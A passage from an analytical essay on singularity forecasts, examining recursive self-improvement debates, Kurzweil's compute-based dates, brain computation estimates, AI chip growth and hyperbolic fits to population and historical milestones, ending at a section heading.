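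Cunningham and colleagues' calculation could also be too pessimistic, because it omits the money that companies earn from better AI and spend on more computers. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. With a narrow acceleration, a system could surpass all of humanity combined in programming and much of mathematics but still fall well short of humanity's total output.

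### One leader or many

Even a broad explosion would not necessarily produce a single intelligence that exceeds everyone. In his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". He meant that within weeks or hours, one AI would become far smarter than anything else and could soon deliver advances that would take people decades.

Robin Hanson doubted that self-improvement would be local, with one AI or company outgrowing everyone else. His debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, opens with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it expects to outgrow the rest of the economy. Hanson thought investors should be sceptical, because any company depends on countless tools and ideas from elsewhere, and its own ideas leak out. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson believes a single AI would be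 insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so the whole world's research would drive AI forward.

The exponent r affects this question too. If two identical AIs share nothing and one is half a year behind the other, then with the 10 per cent starting pace used above and r = 1, the leader is always 5 per cent ahead. If r is ½, its percentage lead shrinks. If r is 2, the lead grows without limit, and when the leader reaches humanity's 8.3 billion, its rival has reached only about 20. A small head start is therefore enough for Yudkowsky's scenario if r is large enough.

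But real laboratories do learn from each other. Burtsev gives each one a reproduction number, which is how much further gain each unit of gain produces after one round of development. Suppose a gain of 1 in either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.6 there and 0.5 in the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they gain 1.1 for every 1, so both accelerate together, which is close to Hanson's picture.

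If one of them stopped sharing, its rival would get back only 0.6 and would slow down. The secretive laboratory would then have less to learn from its rival and would eventually slow down too. A laboratory can pull away from the others for good only if its own number is above 1, and its development cycle still limits its speed. With a number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, Burtsev's formula implies that a gain takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers or computers the laboratory has. That is much longer than hours or weeks, though an AI might also shorten the cycle.

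Anthropic evidently believes that knowledge could leak. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study partly on the grounds that the details might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If laboratories keep such secrets and one laboratory's loop becomes self-sustaining, a single system could overtake everybody else, including rival AIs. If the secrets leak, AIs might together do far more than all people can, without any single AI exceeding the rest of the world combined.

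## Dates from counting computation

The best-known dates for the singularity are based on counts of computation, not measurements of ability. A forecaster estimates how many calculations a brain performs per second, multiplies by the number of people, and works out when computers will reach the total. Ray Kurzweil did this in 2001 and 2005. Readers often confuse three of his dates: the early 2030s, 2045 and 2049.

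### From one brain to ten billion

In the 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil estimated that one human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He rounded the human population up to ten billion, which gave a total of 2 × 10²⁶ cps for humanity.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by scaling up computer models of small parts of it. This gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations per second (cps), and he used 10¹⁶ to be safe. At that rate, ten billion brains would together perform 10²⁶ cps.

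He also fitted a curve to the price of computing in the twentieth century. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the computing speed S that $1,000 buys is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula has the year in an exponent inside another exponent, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. For 1900 it gives about one calculation every 28 hours, and for 2000 about 2.5 billion per second. It reaches one brain (10¹⁶ per second) in 2023 and all of humanity (10²⁶) in 2049. The essay's figures for the brain and for humanity are twice as high, but it gives the same two years because the formula's output doubles in less than a year at this pace. The essay also forecasts that one cent will buy a brain's worth of computing in about 2037 and humanity's in about 2059.

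### Level in the early 2030s, a singularity in 2045

The date for $1,000 depends on the price of computing. People own far more than $1,000 worth of computers, so the world's computers combined must match humanity in computing power long before a single $1,000 computer does.

Kurzweil estimated the computing power of all machines by multiplying how much computation a dollar buys by annual spending. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, and the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. One year's new hardware therefore adds at least 10²⁶ cps, as much as all living human brains. Kurzweil thus puts machines level with humanity in the early 2030s, but he keeps the word "singularity" for 2045. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps and $1 trillion to buy a billion times that, which is the "billion" in his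 famous sentence.

AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no clear reason why a billionfold lead would transform the world when drawing level would not. The choice matters a great deal to the date. If spending stays at $1 trillion a year, his formula gives these years for a year's new hardware to reach various multiples of humanity's 10²⁶:

| Multiple of humanity's computation | Year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 |
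| 1,000 | 2034 |
| 1 million | 2042 |
| 1 billion | 2049 |

The formula puts the first crossing several years earlier than the book's text does, and the billionfold lead about four years later. For 2045, it gives a roughly 25-million-fold lead. That would be just as astonishing, but it makes 2045 a round judgement about when change becomes profound rather than a date set by a particular threshold.

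Kurzweil also compares a year's *production* of hardware with humanity's total capacity, when he should compare all the hardware in use. AI Impacts calls this a minor gap. If production doubles every year and nothing wears out, all the older machines together equal the newest year's output (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on). The total is then twice the year's production, so the machines match humanity's capacity only one year sooner.

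### The forecast against the record

Kurzweil's formula implied that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. Kurzweil gave the latest figure in a *Science Friday* radio interview as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives half a trillion per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Both sources give a 75-quadrillionfold improvement since 1939, which fits only the higher figure. Computing was therefore 20 to 75 times as expensive as he had forecast.

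Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out, and that the amount doubles about every 16 months. His formula implied a roughly 220,000-fold improvement by 2023. Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, which many people had doubted, but the growth rate did not rise as the formula required. The online essay *Halfway to the Singularity* argues that few trends keep up the same pace for twenty years, so his forecasts get less accurate the further ahead he looks.

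The slower pace delays some of his dates much more than others. Suppose $1,000 bought 5 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2024 and that amount doubles every 16 months. A trillion dollars' worth of new hardware would match humanity's 10²⁶ cps in about 2034, only slightly later than he said. The same spending would not buy a billion times that capacity until about 2074. In 2045 it would buy about 275 times humanity's capacity, and no plausible increase in spending could make up the remaining factor of almost four million.

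The 2024 book keeps the 2045 date but describes a different event, in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and gain "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". It now compares an augmented human with the same person's unaided brain. Someone with a millionfold advantage would still have only 1/8,300 of the computation of 8.3 billion ordinary brains, and if everyone had the same advantage, no one would exceed everyone else combined.

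This target is much easier to reach. On the 16-month trend, the hardware for a million brains would cost about $360,000 in 2045 at 10¹⁶ cps per brain, or $3,600 at 10¹⁴. Kurzweil seems to have some sympathy for the lower cps figure. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*, which collects lines from the book, includes his recollection of arguing in 1993 that about 10¹⁴ would be enough to begin to emulate human intelligence.

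### How much computation a brain needs

The roboticist Hans Moravec also arrived at about 10¹⁴ in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He started from the retina because he knew from building robots how much computation similar work takes. The retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second, and a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to replace it. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue that does this processing, so scaling up by weight gives a little under 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

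A major strength of Moravec's method is that it measures useful work, but he assumes that a gram of cortex does about as much of this work as a gram of retina. This assumption is difficult to test because nobody knows how to write a program that replaces most of the cortex.

The most thorough survey is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith used FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second), the modern counterpart of cps. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and saw less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

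One of his methods, like Kurzweil's in 2001, starts from the number of connections between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the connections together carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second per connection is closer to a neuron's maximum firing rate than to its average.

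The upper limit of 10²¹ comes from physics. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, however it works. Estimates for a faithful copy of every neuron's chemistry are higher than those for a machine that only does the same jobs as a brain. Kurzweil's estimate for such a copy was 10¹⁹.

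Experts therefore disagree by a factor of at least 10,000, but exponential growth in computing makes the effect on the date much smaller. A tenfold higher estimate requires log₂(10), or about 3.3, extra doublings. That delays the date by about two years if computing doubles every seven months, a little over three if it doubles every year, and five if it doubles every 18 months. Kurzweil makes this argument against critics of his brain estimate, and it is a good one as long as the growth continues.

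### Fifteen million brains

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made the first careful count of the world's machines in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They estimated that in 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could together carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, and that this capacity had grown by 58 per cent a year since 1986, doubling every 18 months. At Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ per brain, that equalled 640 human brains. If capacity had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached his 10²⁶ in about 2043, roughly a decade later than he forecast.

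Since then, much of the growth has come from specialised AI chips, which Epoch AI counts in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's total exceeded 15 million in January 2026. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the last quarter of 2025. The difference is about half a doubling, which hardly matters here.

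An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak, in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain is the same, so by his estimate each H100 equivalent counts as one brain. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips amounted to at least 15 million H100 equivalents. To match the 8.3 billion people alive, the total would have to grow 553-fold from 15 million, which takes 9.1 doublings.

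The summary *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch AI's growth rate, with a 90 per cent interval of six to eight months for the doubling time. At seven months per doubling, AI chips would match humanity in 2031. The six-to-eight-month interval gives dates from mid-2030 to early 2032. The table counts from January 2026 and also shows the result if the doubling time returns to the 18 months that Hilbert and López found. It treats an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP as equivalent, which is rough but good enough at this scale.

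| Needed per brain, per second | Estimate | Doublings left | Level if doubling takes 7 months | Level if doubling takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end | 2.5 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 5.8 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, central | 9.1 | 2031 | 2039 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 12.4 | 2033 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end | 15.8 | 2035 | 2049 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil, every neuron | 22.4 | 2039 | 2059 |
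| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 29.0 | 2042 | 2069 |

At the current pace, Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain's computing power gives 2033, so his early date has held up well. Computing got cheaper more slowly than he expected, but companies made up the difference by spending heavily on AI chips, a factor he did not emphasise.

That growth rate is hard to sustain, because total installed compute can't keep growing at a faster rate than the yearly additions to it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed grew by a factor of 2.7. If both settled at 2.7 times a year, the date based on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain would move from 2031 to 2032.

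Electricity is a more serious obstacle. The Decoder reports that the 15 million H100 equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. A 553-fold increase at the same efficiency would take more than 5,500 gigawatts, while all the world's power stations now produce roughly 3,500 on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years while its electrical capacity went from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, so computing per watt rose by about a third each year. If efficiency kept improving at that rate until 2031, the chips would still need about 1,200 gigawatts, a third of the world's present electricity, compared with about 170 for eight billion human brains.

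So 2031 looks early for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, unless the brain needs less computation than Carlsmith thought or efficiency improves much faster. The 18-month column may be too slow, given companies' existing commitments to new data centres. The 2030s seem a reasonable guess for the hardware.

### The world's computers are not one mind

A date in the 2030s would apply to all AI chips together, whereas the combined-humanity threshold is about one intelligence. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies compete with each other and rent much of their computing power to unrelated customers, so the chips' combined computing power should not be counted as one intelligence.

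A single developer's fleet is a better candidate for one intelligence than all the world's AI chips together. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is 0.02 per cent of humanity's computation, and matching humanity would take 12.2 more doublings. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its fleet every year, it would get there in early 2032, about a year after the world total. But even if the world total kept doubling every seven months, OpenAI would by then be using over a third of the world's AI chips, up from about a tenth at the end of 2025.

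Even OpenAI's fleet does not normally work as a unit, because some of its chips train new models, some run experiments, and some answer millions of unrelated questions. A single site is closer to one machine. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the largest site has doubled in capacity about every seven months, roughly the same rate as the world total. If that continued, the largest data centre would match humanity several years after the world's chips did, and the delay would be longer if it held a smaller share of those chips.

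### From hardware to ability

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he says that whether the software will exist is the more controversial question. He expected to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design, and argued that brain scanners, like hardware, were improving exponentially. AI Impacts points out that he never compared the two rates, so "fast" progress in software might still have been too slow for his date.

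Copying the brain turned out to be unnecessary, but powerful hardware does not by itself give a machine human abilities. Frontier, the top supercomputer of 2023, performed about 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Kurzweil's 2024 book. That matches the computation of 100 brains by his estimate and 1,000 by Carlsmith's. Yet Frontier could not do the work of 100 scientists, because the software for it did not exist.

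Counts based on whole brains can also overestimate the computation a task needs. An ordinary phone plays chess better than any person, with a tiny fraction of a brain's computation. The brain did not evolve to play chess, and a program that does only one thing can need very little computation. The ratio of computation to ability therefore varies from task to task, but a count based on whole brains has to assume one ratio for all of them.

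The brain estimates also cover only the computation needed to run a trained mind, not to train it. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty times as many. GPT-4 stored far more facts than any thirty-year-old knows, but it could not do most thirty-year-olds' jobs. Either its training used computation much less efficiently than a brain does, or Carlsmith's estimate is too low.

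Defenders of the method reply that computation has been the best available guide to progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* calls growth in computing power "a crucial ingredient" in the improvement of AI. Researchers knew the main method of training neural networks by the 1980s, but it produced its most impressive results only after 2010, when they could run it on far more powerful chips. Kurzweil also has a strong record. He told Science Friday that when he forecast human-level AI within thirty years, others expected it to take a hundred on average. In 2026 his forecast of 2029 looks much more accurate than theirs.

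*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that a tenfold increase in training computation lowered a model's prediction error by about 11 per cent, and that this held over many orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that more computation brings more ability, but much weaker evidence that equal computation brings equal ability, which forecasting a crossing date requires. The curve is smooth, but no point on it corresponds to one person, let alone to 8.3 billion. Computation has also grown alongside money, data and the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to it may be due to them.

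The defenders could even argue that counting chips gives dates that are too late, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as recent estimates suggest, and chips keep doubling every seven months, the effective total grows almost tenfold a year. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that total would reach humanity's level in 2028 instead of 2031. But those estimates only compare new AI programs with older ones, so they don't measure how much computation either needs compared with a brain. If current programs still use computation 100 times less effectively than people do, threefold yearly gains would take about four years to close that gap.

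## Dates from the acceleration of technology

Other forecasters base their dates on the pace of history instead of on brains and chips. They list history's turning points, note that the gaps between them have shrunk, and calculate when the gaps would reach zero. Most of their dates fall between 2018 and 2106. Some also think such a date marks the end of acceleration, so they expect progress to slow down just when Kurzweil expects it to become overwhelming.

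### From shrinking gaps to a date

Suppose history's turning points came in the years 1000, 1500, 1750 and 1875. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, each half as long as the one before. If the halving continued, infinitely many turning points would occur before 2000.

The forecaster converts each gap into a rate, so a gap of 500 years becomes 1/500 of a turning point per year. The rates then follow the equation

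y = C/(t0 − t)

where y is the rate in year t, C is a constant, and t0 is the year in which the formula reaches infinity. In this example t0 is 2000 and C is 2. In the year 1500, for instance, 500 years remain, and 2/500 is one turning point every 250 years. C is larger if the gaps shrink more slowly.

Real turning points never fit a curve exactly, so the forecaster tries many values of t0 and keeps the one whose curve is closest to the data. The usual measure of closeness is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that fits the data no better than their average does.

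### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous date of this kind comes from population. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time half the remaining years pass. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population, which was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

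On November 13, 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Von Foerster had chosen the exact day as a joke, because it was his birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion.

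In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason for population to grow this way, in a passage that *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022) quotes at length. He argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors, and that everyone can use an invention however many people there are. If better technology in turn feeds more people, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

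The loop broke when people who had become richer chose to have fewer children. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out and about sixty years before the date it predicted for an infinite population. The curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of data but did not predict this, because nothing in the data up to 1958 showed how people would behave once they had enough to eat and access to contraception.

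### The world economy

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found that population, economic output and share prices had all grown faster than exponentially, and that all three were compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They took the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the transition to a new regime had already begun, with limits and friction slowing growth long before the curve could reach infinity.

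This reading is reasonable, but it makes the date hard to test, because growth that speeds up until 2052 would confirm the curve, while a slowdown eighty years earlier would count as the approach to the singularity. That leaves it unclear what is supposed to happen in 2052.

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful of these fits in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of the world's total output back to 10,000 BCE and added random shocks to the growth equation, so that plagues and runs of good luck could shift the path. His model therefore gives a range of possible dates for the infinity, with a median of 2047. He did not take the infinity literally, but thought it suggested that an economic explosion was possible, most plausibly through AI, and that the human economy was less stable than its recent steady growth implies.

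AI might restore the link that broke in the 1960s, when higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children. A company can spend higher revenue on more copies of an AI, which can then do more research. Roodman's curve shows that the world economy behaved roughly as if such a loop existed for most of its history, but not that AI will restore it. World economic growth slowed from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s, whereas a hyperbola requires the rate to keep rising.

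Robin Hanson had already shown that much the same history fits a curve with no infinity in it. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides economic history into three modes, each with a constant doubling time of its own: 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming, and 6.3 years for industry. (The last figure is the speed towards which the model's economy is heading. The world economy as a whole has grown more slowly, because it still mixes farming with industry.)

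Each new mode was 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Each earlier mode also multiplied the world's output a few hundred times before the next one took over, so Hanson "weakly" concluded that a new mode might appear within the next century. If an AI started with the output of one person and doubled it every two weeks, it would match all of humanity after 33 doublings, or 66 weeks.

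But Hanson's forecast extrapolates from only two jumps, and his new mode is a faster economy, not a single mind. The data for choosing between his steps and Roodman's smooth acceleration are also very uncertain, since estimates of world output before about 1500 are largely guesswork. The choice matters a lot for forecasting, because hyperbolic growth should build up steadily before the explosion, while a new mode could begin after decades of ordinary growth.

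### From the Milky Way to the internet

Lists of milestones go back much further than data on population or output. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, collected lists of the most important events from a range of scholars and reference works and merged them into 28 "canonical milestones". They begin with the origin of the Milky Way, about ten billion years ago, and end around 1995 with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil plotted similar lists in *The Singularity Is Near* to argue that evolution and technology form one long acceleration. But Modis concluded from his list that the rate of change was near its peak and would soon decline.

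The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently listed "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the spread of global information networks in 1991. The later entries include the Upper Palaeolithic revolution 40,000 years ago, farming, the first cities, the empires and philosophers of the first millennium BCE, the start of the Middle Ages, and industrial turning points in 1500, 1830 and 1950.

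Andrey Korotayev, a social scientist at HSE University in Moscow, fitted hyperbolas to both lists. Grinin and he give the results as follows, with the exponents rounded to 1:

- **Modis and Kurzweil:** y = 2.05/(2029 − t), with an R² of 0.9989.
- **Panov:** y = 1.89/(2027 − t), with an R² of 0.9991.

These dates are very close to von Foerster's. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, sees them as evidence of a regularity that covers billions of years of evolution. But he finds no reason to share Kurzweil's expectation that technology will accelerate by many orders of magnitude near the singularity. He thinks the date more probably marks an inflexion point, after which evolution on Earth slows down for a long time. This view of the singularity is closest to meaning H on Sandberg's list, whereas most readers of Kurzweil have something like meaning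 A or C in mind.

Adding up the first equation's rates from 1995 to the end of 2026 predicts between five and six new milestones, each on a par with farming or the internet. Modern AI might well count as one, and a generous judge might find another, but five is unlikely. If there were fewer, the acceleration in this series has already stopped, and the 2029 date relies on a trend that no longer holds.

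### Twenty-three transitions in 40,000 years

The most developed version of the method concerns technology alone. In *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020), the series starts 40,000 years ago and rests on a theory of how technology develops. The theory divides history into four "production principles", each of which opens with a technological revolution:

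| Production principle | Start | Length in years | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | 40,000 years ago | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Craft-agrarian | 10,000 years ago | 9,400 | 2,700 | 630 |
| Trade-industrial | 1430 | 525 | 170 | 26 |
| Scientific-cybernetic | 1955 | 135 (forecast) | 40 | 10 (forecast) |

Every principle passes through the same six phases. A new way of producing things emerges in a few places, spreads, and reaches an advanced form. Then it matures, dominates the world, and begins to give way to elements of the next one. The four principles have 24 phases in total, with 23 transitions between them. The rate of technological growth in each phase is 1 divided by the phase's length in years. A phase of 10,000 years has a rate of 0.0001 transitions a year, and one of 26 years has a rate of 0.038.

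Grinin and colleagues fit the curve twice. The first fit uses only the 19 phases that had ended by 1995 and gives 2018 as the best date. The second adds four more phases, which the theory predicts will last 35, 25, 15 and 10 years, and gives 2106. The paper's abstract gives an R² of 0.99, while the fits in the expanded 2022 version have 0.98.

Grinin and colleagues forecast the length of each phase from the proportions of earlier principles. The first phase took up 29 to 33 per cent of each earlier principle, so a first phase of 40 years suggests a whole cycle of about 130, and similar ratios give the lengths of the later phases. They expect the third phase to begin around 2030 with "self-regulating systems", mainly in medicine, because the number of old people is growing quickly, and old people, governments and pension funds will all pay for treatments that keep people healthy and at work.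 Late in the century, they expect ageing to slow technological change, because older societies have fewer children, save more and want fewer new things.

In *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, a 2020 interview with Technology Networks, Korotayev says the 2106 date could be off by 20 to 30 years in either direction. He also says that one singularity already happened in 2018 and that "we now live in a decelerating world". In his account, both dates mark a change from acceleration to slowing, with another period of acceleration between them.

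Sandberg treats the infinity in hyperbolic models as a sign that the pattern must end. That is sensible here too, but it makes t0 only the latest date by which the pattern has to end. World population is the one case here in which everybody agrees that the pattern has ended, and it did so about sixty years before t0. The fit that produces the date 2018 also gives no information about events near 2018, because its last phase ran from 1955 to 1995.

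Korotayev added in the interview that experts expected AI breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields. Within a few years that forecast looked too cautious, but the theory can easily accommodate the faster progress. It treats 1995 to 2030 as a single phase in which existing inventions spread, so web browsers, smartphones and every large language model so far do not count as new transitions.

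These are the dates side by side. Hanson's modes have no t0 and so do not appear.

| Fit | What it follows | t0 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) | World population | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette (2001) | Population, output and share prices | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman (2020) | World output | 2047 (median) |
| Korotayev, from Panov's list | Rate of milestones | 2027 |
| Korotayev, from Modis and Kurzweil's list | Rate of milestones | 2029 |
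| Grinin and colleagues, observed phases | Rate of technological transitions | 2018 |
| Grinin and colleagues, with forecast phases | Rate of technological transitions | 2106 ± 20–30 |

### How much one phase can move the date

Rearranging the equation shows where the dates come from:

t0 = t + C × gap

Each phase therefore gives its own estimate of t0, which is its starting year plus C times its length. In the second fit, where C is 3.32, the four forecast phases give 2111, 2113, 2105 and 2103, all close to 2106. The last two observed phases, which began in 1929 and 1955, give 2015 and 2088. So the 2106 date depends almost entirely on phases that have not ended, most of which have not begun.

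The evidence for those phases is partly circular. Grinin and colleagues cite the stable proportions across all four production principles, but they forecast five of the fourth principle's six phases from the proportions of the other three. Only the first three principles can count as evidence, and even their dates are disputable, since a historian could easily start the "fourth phase" of hunting and gathering a thousand years earlier or later.

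The 2018 date is calculated without forecasts, but it depends heavily on the phase that began in 1955. Refitting the same table without that phase moves the best date to about 1970, and R² is still 0.98. A forecaster who had used this method in the early 1950s would have expected the singularity within twenty years.

The high R² is also weak evidence for 2018 in particular. With all 19 phases in the fit, a t0 of 1985 or 2050 still gives an R² of 0.97. The phases range from 10,000 years to 26, and most of the R² comes from following that decline. Whether the singularity is 40,000 or 40,050 years away barely affects the fit to the oldest phases. Only the last few phases help distinguish between those dates, and the curve fits the last two badly. It gives about 27 years for the phase from 1955 to 1995, which lasted 40, and about 37 years for the phase before it, which lasted 26.

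R² also makes the fit look better than it is here, because the fit uses logarithms and so counts an error of a third the same for a phase of 30 years as for one of 3,000. This is reasonable for describing 40,000 years of history but works poorly for choosing between dates within one lifetime, since an error of a third in the last phase shifts the forecast by decades.

### Who chooses the milestones

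People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, and this alone can produce a hyperbola. If somebody lists one important event from 2 years ago, one from 4 years ago, then 8, 16, 32 and so on, each event is followed by the next after half the time that separates it from the present. The event of 16 years ago, for example, is followed by another 8 years later. The rate of events then fits y = C/(t0 − t) exactly, with C equal to 2 and t0 equal to the day the list was written, so a list written in 1926 would have put the singularity in 1926.

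The values of C for the two long lists are 2.05 and 1.89, about what this habit would produce. The habit doesn't explain everything, because Modis and Panov compiled their lists in the early 2000s and the fitted dates are some 25 years later. The acceleration is surely partly real, since hardly anyone would claim that tools changed as much between 30,000 and 29,000 years ago as they did in the last thousand years. But a bias towards the present also moves t0 closer to the present, and nobody has measured how much of the fit it accounts for.

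Defenders can reply that Modis, Panov and von Foerster worked independently and arrived at dates within three years of one another. Von Foerster's population data are the most persuasive of the three sets of evidence, since nobody chose which people to count. Grinin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.93 between their rates of technological growth and Kremer's estimates of world population, as Kremer's theory predicts.

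I think this agreement supports the claim that population and technology sped up together over thousands of years, but gives much less support to the shared date. Two quantities that both rise steeply for 40,000 years will correlate strongly whatever the connection between them. The milestone lists also overlap a great deal, as Grinin and colleagues acknowledge when they match Panov's revolutions to their own. Johansen and Sornette also included population, and got a date 25 years later. Population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1960s. If the technological curve depends on population, it should have bent at about the same time, and the agreement of the two curves on 2027 would now be a reason to doubt the date.

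How to weigh each milestone is also a matter of judgement. Panov's list gives the origin of life and the spread of information networks one entry each. In the scheme of Grinin and colleagues, a historian might end the current phase in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, instead of 2030, which would shorten it from 35 years to 27. That change would move the phase's estimate from 2049 to 2037 with the C of the first fit, and from 2111 to 2085 with the C of the second.

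### A singularity on a Tuesday

A half-serious experiment with AI data shows how a precise date can come out of almost nothing. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models;
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model;
- the time between major releases;
- the share of code that the programming assistant Copilot writes;
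- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

The result was a Tuesday in 2034, to the millisecond, with a countdown clock.

When Pedersen fitted one date to all five series at once, the best t0 was infinitely far away, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the very distant future is nearly a straight line, and straight lines fitted the data well. Any finite answer was just the edge of the range the computer had searched. So Pedersen fitted each series separately and kept those with a finite best date. Only the count of papers had one, so the date comes from that series alone. A reader later found three wrong exam scores, but correcting them did not change the date because it did not depend on the scores.

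Pedersen acknowledges all this and concludes that human attention is accelerating, not machine ability. Even that conclusion is slightly too strong, because a count of papers that use a fashionable word will level off when the fashion passes. The other four series can't establish that machines improve at a constant rate either. Exam scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they must flatten out however able the models become, and the Copilot series has only two points, which any curve with two free constants can fit exactly.

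The rule for keeping a series guarantees a date if just one series happens to curve upwards. With a hundred series instead of five, a few would probably curve upwards by chance. Forecasters who work with historical milestones have the same freedom to choose which list to use, where to start it and whether to include phases that have not happened. Unlike Pedersen, they rarely describe the lists that gave no date.

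### From a rate of change to one intelligence

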